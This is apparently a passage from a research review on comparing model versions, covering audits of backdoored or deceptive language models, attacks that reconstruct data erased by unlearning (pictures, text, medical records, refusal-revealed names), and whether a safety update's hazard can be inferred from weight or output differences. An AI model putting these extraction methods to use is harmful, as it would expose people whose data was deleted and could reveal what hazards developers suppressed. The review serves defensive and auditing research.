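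GPT-6 Astra picked the right model in all ten attempts when the poison had been part of the training from the start. When the researchers had added the poison to a finished model with a little extra training, it picked correctly in seven of ten, which could be luck. The second case is much more like comparing two releases, because the files differ by small changes spread over all the weights. There, GPT-6 Astra recognized the two models as related versions but mostly concluded, wrongly, that the extra training had taught one of them to stop writing early.

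In another test, GPT-6 Astra had to say which of two LoRA adapters was malicious. One malicious adapter, for example, made a model always lie. GPT-6 Astra was right in 23 of 32 cases, but it did no better than guessing when the malicious adapter had a backdoor. Across all these tests, it never found the keyword or described the harmful behavior. Goworek and colleagues did their experiments in a three-day sprint, so the counts are small.

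A model that reads raw weights may also fall back on familiar answers when it can't work something out. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, again without tools. Claude calculated some things correctly, such as roughly how many training steps one network had taken. But it said that a network trained on satellite photographs was trained on animal pictures, and that three networks trained on fast food images were trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of vehicle and animal photographs.

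Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a network that had actually learned CIFAR-10. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, and every name was wrong. A model reading a safety update could make the same mistake. It might find that the update affects one cluster of requests and report that they concern biological weapons only because developers often mention that hazard.

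Ahmed also describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tried to distinguish a model trained to flatter its users from an honest one. It failed with the weights alone but succeeded once it could inspect attention patterns, which come from running the models.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether access to a network's weights helps a language model find patterns the network has learned. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated hospital patients and planted an unexpected pattern in some, such as a risk that climbs once a laboratory value passes 6. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra recovered these patterns from networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. When it could run calculations, it recovered the pattern in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well whether its calculations could use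 the weights or only the network's predictions.

In the same study, Liu and Yang trained one network on records that left out some deaths among older women farmers, so it underestimated their risk. GPT-6 Astra with the calculator identified this group in all six attempts. A script that used only predictions found the group in under a second, though it put the age cutoff at 70 instead of 65. As in Bulut's study, the people who wrote the script knew what kind of flaw to look for.

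A few thousand well-chosen inputs can cover most of what these tiny networks do, but no one can cover a language model's possible prompts that way. Reading a language model's weights could therefore be more useful. So far, though, in both studies the same auditor has done as well or better when it could compare outputs.

### From planted backdoors to safety updates

Most of this evidence comes from backdoors, which differ from refusals in one important respect. In Bulut's updates, the effect reveals the problem. Someone who learns that web requests now go to another address knows what is wrong, even without knowing the secret phrase. Refusal training only adds an apology, so identifying the hazard requires knowing which requests trigger it.

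An outsider would therefore need a method that recovers conditions, and such methods have the weakest record. Goel and colleagues' adapters identified no triggers, and neither did GPT-6 Astra when it read raw weights. Khilar's method recovered parts of triggers, but each trigger was a fixed phrase that appeared word for word in the training data. People can word a request for the checklist for Odette's stagehands in many ways. If most of the training requests contained "stagehands", that word might still stand out, but Khilar did not test such a case.

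Weight differences from unlearning might reveal more. Eldan and Russinovich trained their model to replace words from the Harry Potter books with ordinary ones, which is close to replacing "test" with "invalid". Bulut's table of directions ignores sign, so it could list an erased word as well as its substitute. The table about the last MLP leaves out scores that fall, so it would list only the substitutes. Zhong and Raghunathan's tests on unlearned models suggest that these directions do respond to the erased subject.

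Backdoor experiments also tend to make the change easy to find. In Bulut's data, between 4% and 22% of the training examples carried the backdoor, and the rest were programming examples. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 updates when the share was 22%, but 11 of 16 when it was 4%. In a general release, examples about one hazard could make up a far smaller share of the training data.

### Reading without a brief or references

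Bulut's reviewer also has help that an outsider might lack. The brief lists the update's purposes, so the reviewer can disregard changes that fit them. The instructions define a security problem largely by where code sends data, which points toward the planted redirect. The example tasks matter even more, because they determine which 115 tokens the script feeds into the last MLP. The singular directions alone showed both "test" and "invalid" in only ten of the 17 backdoored updates Bulut examined during development.

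Someone comparing two releases may have only a line about "various improvements". To build the second table, they would have to guess what kind of text the update concerns, which is what they are trying to find out. An auditor is better placed if the developer has published a detailed account of the update, because they can use it as the brief and look for changes it leaves out.

Reference updates are easier to replace, because an outsider can fine-tune the earlier version on ordinary data. But Bulut tested only references made with the same settings as the updates under review, and an outsider usually doesn't know the developer's settings. In Khilar's experiments, mismatched settings caused false alarms on two of six clean models, and rescaling the weight changes to a common size eliminated the false alarms. The kind of reference can also matter, since TRACE detected backdoors no better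 than guessing until Bao and colleagues gave it examples of backdoored updates.

Without another version of a model for comparison, an auditor can't be sure whether an oddity is a change. In an experiment from *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), two Claude Opus 5 auditors could run the model they were given but had no other version of it. One found every edit in a tampered model, while the other mistook an ordinary quirk of the untouched version for tampering.

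Bulut describes a pilot that ran into the same difficulty. A frontier model identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when the other model was a clean fine-tune, but it flagged only 2 of 17 when it had to judge each model alone. It had often found the changed output but didn't flag it as a backdoor without finding the trigger.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of other networks without comparing them to an earlier version. One such question was whether a signal path was unusually strong. In its best test, the model detected 94% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones, even though its training data contained no backdoors. The tested networks had only about 2,000 weights, and the model's answers were about anomalies in those weights, not what a network had learned to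 do.

An outsider with two releases has the earlier version but lacks a reference that closely matches the update. For a narrow safety patch, they could make one by fine-tuning the earlier version on similar but harmless text. For a general release, the ideal reference would be the same release without the safety training, which usually only the developer could produce.

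## Recovering erased data from a before-and-after pair

A deletion can be easier to study than a general release because the models before and after it may differ in little else. Suppose a patient asks a developer to remove their medical record from an open-weight model. The developer retrains the model without the record and publishes the new version. Anyone who kept the earlier version can then compare two models whose only intended difference is that record.

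A model with a single weight shows why this is a problem. Odette's theater trains one to guess the age of a stagehand. The model gives the same answer, w, for everybody, so training sets w to the average age, which is 50 for her ten stagehands. One of them then asks the theater to delete his data. The theater retrains the model on the other nine, and w falls to 47. Someone who knows both weights and the number of stagehands can work out his age:

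10 × 50 − 9 × 47 = 77

The deletion was perfect, since the new model is exactly what the theater would have had if the stagehand had never worked there. That is also why subtracting one model from the other reveals his age. If two stagehands had left at once, the subtraction would have given only the sum of their ages.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers often try to undo the data's effect instead. The theater could take one training step backwards, in the direction that increases the model's error on the departed stagehand:

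w(new) = w + α × 2(w − age)

Here 2(w − age) is the gradient, the rate at which the squared error (w − age)² changes with w, and α sets the size of the step. With α = 0.05 and an age of 77, w falls from 50 to 47.3. Someone who knows α can solve for the age, and even without α they can tell that the stagehand was older than 50, because the weight went down. The direction of the change reveals little when there is only one weight, but a real network has millions, and the direction in which they all move can be specific enough to identify a picture.

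*How Secure Is Forgetting?* (K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) calls retraining without the data exact unlearning, and calls updates that need less compute, such as the single step, approximate unlearning. Only four of the 32 works in its survey of unlearning and attacks deal with reconstructing data.

### Rebuilding an erased picture

One of the four is by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, who introduced what they call unlearning inversion. They worked with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as dogs and airplanes. They treat the difference between the two versions' weights as an estimate of the erased picture's gradient. Starting from an arbitrary trial picture, they adjust its pixels to minimize

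−cos(trial picture's gradient, weight difference) + α × roughness of the trial picture

The cosine compares only directions, so the outsider doesn't need to know the step size. The roughness term, weighted by another constant α, penalizes large differences between neighboring pixels.

When the researchers erased one picture with a single step, they could usually recognize the object in the reconstruction. After full retraining they mostly couldn't, because training involves random choices that also change the weights. Some objects were still recognizable after retraining when the private training set had only eight pictures. Erasing many pictures at once also made reconstruction harder, because the weight difference mixes their effects together. The researchers showed five readable reconstructions, selected from an erasure of 128 pictures.

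Hu and colleagues also tested what someone could learn without the weights. For each of ten classes, they made ten artificial pictures that the original model classified with near certainty, then checked which class the updated model had lost the most confidence in. When they had erased a whole class of about 50 pictures, this identified the right class every time after approximate unlearning and nine times out of ten after retraining. When they had erased only about five pictures from a class, it was right nine times out of ten after approximate unlearning and three times out of ten after retraining.

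They tried three defenses against the reconstruction of pictures. Adding enough noise to blur the reconstructions lowered the updated model's accuracy by about 7%, and deleting its least important weights lowered it by 17% or more. Training the updated model a little further on 100 extra pictures blurred the reconstructions just as much and, at moderate settings, raised accuracy. They concluded that all three defenses reduced accuracy too much, but their results for the extra training are better than that conclusion suggests. An ordinary release has a similar effect to the extra training, because it combines a deletion with other training.

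Sometimes an outsider has only the updated model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, trying to identify which class of pictures a developer had erased. For each class, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the model was as confident as possible that the noise belonged to that class. The resulting images still looked like noise, but the model was usually less confident about the erased class than about the others.

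This method sorted about 98.5% of classes correctly into erased and kept when it had access to the weights, and about 77% when it didn't. Zheng and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random guessing, but that baseline is too low. Their datasets have ten classes, so when a developer has erased one, labeling every class as kept would be right 90% of the time. The method exceeded that 90% only when it had the weights. When three classes were erased, labeling every class as kept would score 70%, compared with about 90% for the method with the weights and 75% without them.

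The version that uses the weights failed when more than four classes were erased. An alternative that needs a few of the training pictures worked better. It trains new final layers on small sets of pictures and compares them with the updated model's final layer, much as TRACE compares an unknown update with reference copies. Its best variant was right in 92% of cases with one erased class and 96% with three.

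### Finding texts that would cause the same change

Rebuilding a picture depends on changing pixels slightly and checking whether the match improves. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because there is nothing halfway between "trapdoor" and "table". *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects from existing texts instead of composing new ones. The paper studied data that fine-tuning had added, but the same reasoning applies to erased data.

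The method starts with a pool of public texts, which the fine-tuned model labels. For each text, it computes the training step that text would cause in the model's last layer. It then builds a set of texts whose summed steps point as closely as possible in the direction of ΔW. Judging the set as a whole matters because the texts that match best individually tend to resemble one another, and training on those alone worked worse than training on random ones.

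To test a selection, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. A copy trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages sorted news stories by topic with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. On a task with 14 categories, the accuracies were 60%, 40% and 88%, in the same order.

The selected passages taught the model something similar, but they were hardly more like the real texts than random passages were. On the researchers' measure of distance between two collections, the selected news passages scored 1.07, random ones scored 1.11, and texts taken from the real training data would have scored about 0.69. The method can pick out the original texts only if they are in the pool. An outsider might still learn an update's subject by finding which texts in a varied pool fit ΔW best. For an erasure, they would look for texts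 whose training steps point opposite to ΔW, which Morris and colleagues didn't try.

A coarser goal is to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data was about each subject. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) creates 15 intermediate models between the two versions, in effect by adding fractions of the task vector to the earlier one. For each model, it measures how strongly sample texts on each subject would push the model toward the later version. A small network trained on fine-tunes with known proportions then converts these measurements into an estimate.

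| Method | Average error, BERT | Average error, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Comparing the two versions' errors on the same texts | 6.3 points | 14.1 points |
| WARP, best variant | 4.6 points | 10.4 points |

The errors are in percentage points per subject. The weights clearly helped here, though on BERT most of the improvement over equal shares was possible without them. Both models are small and old, and Huang and colleagues haven't tested the method on large models that go through several stages of training. The method also requires a list of the possible subjects and sample texts for each. If one hazard accounted for 1% of the data in a general release, an error of several points would hide it.

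### Text that a perfect deletion exposes

Comparing what the two versions predict has recovered far more text than comparing their weights. Suppose a developer erases a biography of Odette that says she was born in Lyon. After the words "Odette was born in", the earlier version gives "Paris" a probability of 40% and "Lyon" 30%. The updated version gives "Paris" 45% and "Lyon" 5%. Someone who uses only the earlier version would guess Paris, which is wrong. But "Lyon" lost most of its probability in the update, which suggests that the erased biography contained that word.

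*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea by combining the two versions' predictions to boost words that the deletion made less likely. This reverses the amplification that Aranguri and McGrath used to exaggerate what an update had added. The method needs the scores behind each prediction but not the weights, so it could also work on a closed model if someone had saved the old scores before the deletion.

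The researchers fine-tuned two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on collections of text. They then fine-tuned the original models again with 10% of the text left out, which is exact unlearning for the fine-tuning data. They gave the attack the first half of each erased passage, or the question for the fictional authors, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Erased text | Model | Updated version alone | Earlier version alone | Both versions |
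|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Fictional authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Fictional authors | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The fair baseline is the earlier version alone, because anyone who has both versions can prompt the earlier one directly. Using the updated version as well recovered more text in every case, and for Phi-1.5 it more than doubled the amount recovered from news articles and biology papers. The gain shrank when the researchers trained the models for longer, because the earlier version could then reproduce more of the text by itself.

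Wu and colleagues also generated 1,000 fictional medical records and erased 100 of them. In their scenario, the attacker knows details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attacker recovered 14% of the erased records exactly using the earlier version alone, 21% using both versions, and none using the updated version alone. A developer who tested only the updated version would therefore have concluded that the records were safe.

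More thorough deletion doesn't protect the erased data, because it makes the before-and-after comparison more accurate. To remove Harry Potter from a model, Eldan and Russinovich had to estimate what a model that was never trained on the books would predict. With exact unlearning, the developer publishes a model trained without the deleted text, and an outsider can compare it with the earlier version to see precisely what that text contributed.

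Approximate unlearning revealed less of the erased data than exact unlearning in these tests. For the fictional authors, using only the earlier version of Phi-1.5 recovered 7.0% of the answers. Adding the updated version raised this to 12.0% with exact unlearning and to between 7.3% and 9.0% with the six approximate methods. The gain was smallest where unlearning had most damaged the rest of the model, since the two versions then differed in many ways unrelated to the erased text.

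Hu and colleagues found the opposite with images, where approximate unlearning leaked more than retraining, probably because they compared weights. A single unlearning step leaves the gradient almost intact in the weight difference, whereas retraining obscures it with random changes. Those changes affect predictions much less, because predictions depend more on what the model has learned than on which weights store it.

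The number of erased texts also made little difference to how well Wu and colleagues could recover them, though a larger number of erased pictures made rebuilding them much harder. The opening of each passage determines which erased text the models continue, so the others don't interfere. For the same reason, training on unrelated text was only a weak defense. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated text as they had erased, the recovery rate fell slightly but stayed well above that of the earlier version alone. A deletion made as part of a larger update may therefore still expose the erased text to someone who knows how it begins.

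### Refusals that point to the erased name

The attack on deleted text starts from a known opening or question. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) instead try to discover the questions. They use only the updated model's written answers, without its weights, its scores or the earlier version.

Many unlearning methods teach a model to decline questions about the erased material. If a model explains how every other magician's tricks work but declines to explain Odette's, the refusal shows whose secrets the developer removed. The subject can be sensitive even if the model never reveals the answer. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that refuses to discuss one patient in connection with HIV treatment.

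Their attack starts with questions that the developer did not erase and extracts a list of names and a list of question patterns, such as "Where was … born?" It tries combinations of names and patterns, notes which ones the model refuses, and concentrates on the names and patterns that look most suspicious. The other names replace the earlier version as the baseline for comparison.

The researchers tested this on three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, with three unlearning methods and three collections of test questions. One was TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors that Wu and colleagues also used. For each test, the researchers had erased some of the information about one entity, or about one pair of entities in PISTOL, another of the collections.

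| Test collection | Candidate names | Erased target identified | Erased questions recovered | Proposed questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 | 100% | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 24, in ordered pairs | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 | 100% | 87% | 58% |

A proposed question counted as recovered if another language model judged it to be on the same topic as an erased one, even if the wording differed. About a third or more of the proposed questions were wrong, mostly because the updated model also refused questions that had not been erased but were about the same name.

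On PISTOL, a simpler search that tried all 18,216 combinations identified the right pair in only 89% of tests, because the models also refused questions about related pairs. The attack needed 1,000 questions. On TOFU it used 5,000 out of a possible 804,138, but this overstates the saving, because most of the possible questions are rewordings of one another. The attack reduces them to 30 patterns, and asking all 30 about every name would take only 6,690 questions.

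How well unlearning removed the answers was a poor guide to whether the attack could recover the questions. With one unlearning method on PISTOL, the models' answers had no words in common with the erased ones, yet the attack recovered 96% of the erased questions. Developers who check only whether a model still reveals the answers would miss this leak.

The attack did less well when the researchers erased two entities at once. It always ranked both above all the others but didn't reliably identify how many had been erased. In the hardest case, it returned the right number in only four of nine runs and recovered 59% of the questions. The attack also depends on the erased name appearing in questions the developer kept, and on the model refusing noticeably. It might fail on an unlearned model that made up a plausible answer.

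### From personal records to hazardous knowledge

In nearly all of these tests, the outsider already has part of the answer, such as the first half of a passage, a list of names or a choice of ten classes. This is realistic for personal data, because someone looking for a neighbor's medical record knows the neighbor's name and perhaps their date of birth, and records often follow a standard form. So the danger is greatest for the people deletion is supposed to protect. But an outsider who wants to know what hazard a safety update addressed has no opening sentence to prompt the model with.

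None of these studies tried to recover hazardous knowledge. The biology papers in Wu and colleagues' tests come from WMDP's general biology texts, which the benchmark uses as examples of what a model should keep. The tests measure whether an attack can reproduce the text of a scientific paper, not whether it can recover a dangerous ability.

Hazardous knowledge is also harder to isolate than a single record. A patient's file may appear only once in the training data, so deleting it sharply changes a few predictions. But a laboratory technique may be described in thousands of papers and textbooks, each worded differently. To erase it exactly, a developer would have to find every description and retrain the model from scratch. Subtracting one version's weights from the other's would then be nearly meaningless, although an outsider could still compare the two versions' predictions.

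In practice, developers are more likely to use approximate methods such as RMU or circuit breakers. These can make the model produce gibberish, which is a poor guide to what it would have predicted if it had never learned the subject. Wu and colleagues didn't test either method, but their attack would probably gain little from comparing the two versions in these cases, since damage to the updated version weakened it. Exact wording also matters less for a hazard, because a paraphrase of a dangerous procedure is as useful as the original. The earlier version may provide a paraphrase on its own.

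The attack on refusals is easier to apply to safety updates because refusal training produces the signal the attack uses. Most chat models already refuse many kinds of requests, so testing only the updated version wouldn't show which refusals were new. Someone with both versions could exclude requests that the earlier one also refused, as in the behavioral baseline. They would still need a list of candidate subjects that included the right one, which is hard to write for a hazard that nobody outside the company has thought of.

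## Whether the methods work on real releases

Researchers made most of the model pairs in these experiments by briefly training a model on material they had chosen, so they could check each method against a known answer. A developer's release is harder to interpret because it changes many things at once, often after long training, and the exact earlier version may not be public. Someone may also have merged or compressed the weights.

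### Many changes in one update

If a release combines the fix for the stagehands' checklist with other improvements, the Activation Difference Lens averages all the changes. The trace it detects already became weaker when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data. Rank truncation keeps only the largest direction in each matrix, and that direction would more likely relate to code than to Odette.

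A hazard's share of the training data seems to matter more than the number of examples about it. Bao and colleagues varied the two separately and measured the effect on TRACE, their score for harmful training. The share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in the score, compared with 61% to 76% for the number alone. Their training sets had only 50 to 200 examples. If the same holds for refusals in larger sets, a thousand refusals about one hazard could be easy to detect in a small update but very hard to detect in a release trained on a million examples.

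Knowing which weights changed doesn't distinguish the purposes of an update either. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, started from a patch that a language model had written for a small Qwen model. The patch changed 130,188 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and raised the Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.7% to 51.5%. Mendoza-Smith then built a second patch that changed only weights from the same set. With this patch, the Qwen model scored 50.5% but also wrote a harmless marker whenever a trigger appeared.

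But real releases with the same purpose have something in common. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, studied 31 public models from 26 groups, all fine-tuned to answer questions about a record, such as a customer's complaint, by choosing from a few labels. They split each update into a constant part and a part that depends on the prompt. They calculated the constant part by multiplying ΔW by the average activation over 300 prompts.

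In the nine-weight example, ΔW adds (0.6, 0, −0.3) for the activation (1, 0, 1) and nothing for (0, 1, 0). For their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it adds (0.3, 0, −0.15). The constant part therefore adds half the change for both activations, so the condition that distinguished them is lost.

In 20 of the 22 releases that had improved by 8 to 25 points, the constant part alone gave 4.5 to 10.7 points. Averaging the constants from several groups and adding the result to an untouched model improved it by 8.8 to 10.5 points. Constants from models fine-tuned for other purposes gave at most 2 points. The further gains of the strongest releases depended on the prompt and varied between releases. Shared training data could explain some of the similarity, since 11 of the 31 releases came with no information about their training.

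If safety updates work the same way, comparing a release with known updates might show that it includes refusal training. But a constant is the same for every request, so it can't determine which requests the model refuses. That information would have to be in the other part, where Dang and Ngo found less in common.

### Training, merging and compression

Developers usually train a release in several stages, such as imitation of example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. An outsider can't reproduce the whole process, which is a problem for methods that rely on labeled examples of other updates.

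The direction that separates harmful updates from harmless ones can depend even on whether a model was trained with a LoRA adapter or full fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues trained models both ways on the same data and compared the resulting directions. In three of four model families, the two directions were almost at right angles, with cosines below 0.01, while in the fourth they were closely aligned, with a cosine of 0.95. TRACE could still use LoRA references to rank fully fine-tuned models by how harmful their training had been, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But changes in training can shift all the scores up or down, and an outsider with a single release has no others to rank it against.

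Full fine-tuning can also spread a change over more directions than a method examines. In three small models that Bulut fully fine-tuned, the 16 largest directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the change to a typical MLP output matrix. WeightWatch keeps 20 directions per matrix, so it could miss a safety change that is small compared with the rest of a release.

If the developer trained the new model from scratch, an outsider can still compare answers or use a crosscoder, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did. If only the exact earlier version is missing, a close relative may be good enough. Hurtado compared an uncensored Qwen3 assistant with the original assistant and found that the first direction accounted for 100% of the weight change. When Hurtado instead used the raw model from before assistant training, the first direction still accounted for 77%. However, removing refusals is an unusually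 concentrated edit, and assistant training could more easily obscure a subtler one.

Merging means averaging the weights of several models. One of the releases Dang and Ngo studied started from an average of two others. If a developer averages a safety fine-tune with another fine-tune of the same earlier version, the result is

ΔW = ½ΔW(safety) + ½ΔW(other)

The safety change is now half as large, so a method with a fixed threshold may miss it. An outsider also sees only the sum of the safety change and the release's other changes.

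Compressed copies of a model store rounded weights. Suppose the rounding is to the nearest 0.01, and the safety update changed every weight in a matrix by 0.0003. If only one of the outsider's two copies is rounded, rounding errors of up to 0.005 hide the change in nearly every entry. If both are rounded, about 97% of the weights appear unchanged and the rest appear to change by 0.01.

Comparing individual weights is then nearly useless, but the singular directions might still be detectable. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a change of 0.0003 per weight that follows a single pattern has a singular value of about 1.2. Random rounding errors of this size have a largest singular value of about 0.4, so the pattern would stand out, though a change spread over thousands of directions would not.

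### WeightWatch on three public assistants

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried WeightWatch on OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three widely used assistants. They compared each with its base model and scanned a million chats. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read ten of the chats with the highest values and ten of those with the lowest, and summarized each group in at most ten words. The researchers looked through some of these summaries for interesting subjects, then counted how many summaries contained certain words.

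| Word in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics or political | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these counts matched how the models behave. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as Zhong and Raghunathan knew, nobody had documented this about Qwen before. But the counts are only a rough guide, since OLMo used emojis far more often than Llama but had fewer labels that mentioned them.

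OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could also check the labels against it. They had a language model classify 3,000 examples from two stages of OLMo's training.

| Subject | Share of OLMo's training examples | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.8% to 7.7% | 15 |
| Politics | 1.7% to 3.7% | 0 |
| Poetry | 1.0% to 1.3% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.10% to 0.13% | 3 |
| Emojis | 0.07% to 0.13% | 1 |

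For an outsider, the most encouraging result is that WeightWatch detected Midjourney as a training topic from about one training example in a thousand. Few people would think to test a general assistant for that topic. However, WeightWatch produced no label matching politics, which was at least 13 times as common in the data.

Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change a model's behavior. OLMo scored only 8.5% on a test of school mathematics despite all the mathematics examples in its training data, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B. The labels can also omit a subject. Two of the ten chats for one direction in Llama, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics, but the direction's ten-word label didn't mention politics. The other eight chats covered unrelated subjects such as programming and Japanese grammar.

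Many labels just refer to refusals, but a few describe what the model refuses. The published examples mention sexual and hateful content, which any tester would try early. The comparison also covers all the training that turned a raw model into an assistant, so it doesn't show whether WeightWatch could find one new refusal in a later release.

### What questioning both versions can miss

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests how much an outsider can learn from written answers alone. The researchers gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. A program then grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group as a claim, for example "one model gives shorter answers".

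They compared this with a feature-based method, which runs both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often for one model's answers. On new prompts, the two methods' claims were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but the simpler method usually described behavior more directly. For the two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method reported that one used tables to organize information, while the feature-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

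The result sets a baseline for methods based on weights to beat. It doesn't rule out that the weights contain further useful information, because both methods work from the models' written answers. Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this was noticeable on only 3.4% of the test prompts.

Both missed a Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. The model had never stated the assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. The researchers think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

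A refusal is easier to see than a hidden assumption, but only if someone makes a request that triggers it. If one chat in 10,000 concerns the subject of a safety update, a random sample of 1,000 chats has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. A sample of a million would include about 100, but it would still miss any subject that no user has raised.

Weights could be most useful for such subjects and for rare triggers. Bulut points out that the weights behind a hidden behavior are in the model whether or not anyone uses the trigger. A method that searches the vocabulary instead of a collection of chats could therefore find a word no tester had thought of. But so far researchers have mainly shown this with planted backdoors, and even with these, Bulut's reviewer caught more by comparing the two versions' outputs than by examining the weights.

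### How many alarms would be real

Bulut's reviewer flagged 85% of updates with the main backdoor and 2.2% of clean ones. These rates sound good, but most updates that people download are probably clean. As an illustration, suppose one update in a hundred hides something. Among 10,000 updates, the reviewer would catch 85 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 218 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of flags that are right is

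85 / (85 + 218) = 28%

The one in a hundred is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Updates that hide something | Correct flags per 10,000 updates | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 850 | 198 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 85 | 218 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9 | 220 | 4% |

The false alarm rate is uncertain too. Bulut's data are consistent with a rate of up to about 4.1%, which would lower the share of flags that are right from 28% to 17%. At the rates Hurtado's audit had on unfamiliar model families (90% caught, 11% false alarms), only about 8% of flags would be right if one model in a hundred were uncensored. Hurtado's audit also included no harmless models with extra safety training, and such training could cause more false alarms.

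An auditor that declines to judge avoids false alarms but provides little information about clean models. According to Bulut's description of *Lazare, veni foras*, GPT-6 Astra flagged one of 103 unedited public models and gave no verdict on the other 102, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. Of 114 models with planted backdoors, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude flagged 56%.

A method that raises too many false alarms for a hosting site could still help an attacker find the subject of one known update. Suppose a method checked 1,000 candidate subjects, one of them correct, with the same error rates as Bulut's reviewer. It would wrongly flag about 22 subjects and have an 85% chance of flagging the right one. The attacker could then question both versions about only the flagged subjects, which could save a lot of work. Nobody has measured such error rates for subjects, however.

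Questioning the models also produces false leads, because safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft's Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts in one public test but 26.4% of the safe ones too. A new refusal may therefore concern something the developer never meant to restrict.

### Real updates that could test the idea

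No published study seems to have tested whether outsiders can compare two real open-weight releases and name the hazard that a safety update addressed. Such a study would need two models that differ by a documented fix.

Phi-3, Microsoft's family of small open-weight models, comes close. Microsoft trained it in what it calls a "break-fix" cycle. A separate team attacked a candidate version and reported the weaknesses it found, and the developers wrote new training examples to fix them and trained the model again. The attacks covered phishing and cybersecurity, hate speech, sexual content, violence, bias and current events. Over several rounds of this cycle, the share of harmful answers to the team's prompts fell by 75% on average.

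If Microsoft published the candidates from before and after one round, outsiders could compare them and check their guesses against the team's report. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that Microsoft used the same safety datasets, with slightly more examples, for larger Phi-3 models. Researchers could therefore test whether a method that finds a fix in one model also finds it in another.

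But Microsoft describes these versions as internal candidates, not public releases. It also mixed the safety examples with ordinary preference data, so even neighboring candidates would differ in other ways. The published categories are also broad. Naming "violence" would be weak evidence that a method works, since anyone could guess it without comparing weights.

A weakness that Microsoft has already described could provide a more specific pair of model versions. Microsoft's testers found that Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model, would produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech if they drew it into role-playing over several messages. If Microsoft trained this weakness away and released the new weights, outsiders could compare them with the old ones to try to find the role-playing trigger, then check their answer against Microsoft's description.

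OLMo may be the most practical model to test on, because its developers publish both the training data and versions of the model from different stages. Researchers could hide the data from a group of outsiders, give them the weights from before and after a stage, and ask which requests the model had learned to refuse. A second group would have the same amount of time but could only question the two versions, without access to their weights. Some pairs should have no new safety training between them, so that researchers can measure how often each group reports a hazard that isn't there. The stages teach many things at once, as real releases do, but the refusals they teach may cover only familiar subjects. To test whether weights can reveal a hazard nobody would guess, researchers would probably have to add an unusual one to the training data.

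## How developers can make a safety update reveal less, and what that costs

Comparing two versions is most useful when the earlier one still contains the hazard and its weights line up with those of the updated one. Developers can change both conditions, or combine a fix with other changes. Most of these measures were designed to stop people from fine-tuning a removed ability back into a model. They weren't tested against weight comparison, so their effect on it is partly guesswork, but the research does show their drawbacks.

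### Leaving the hazard out from the start

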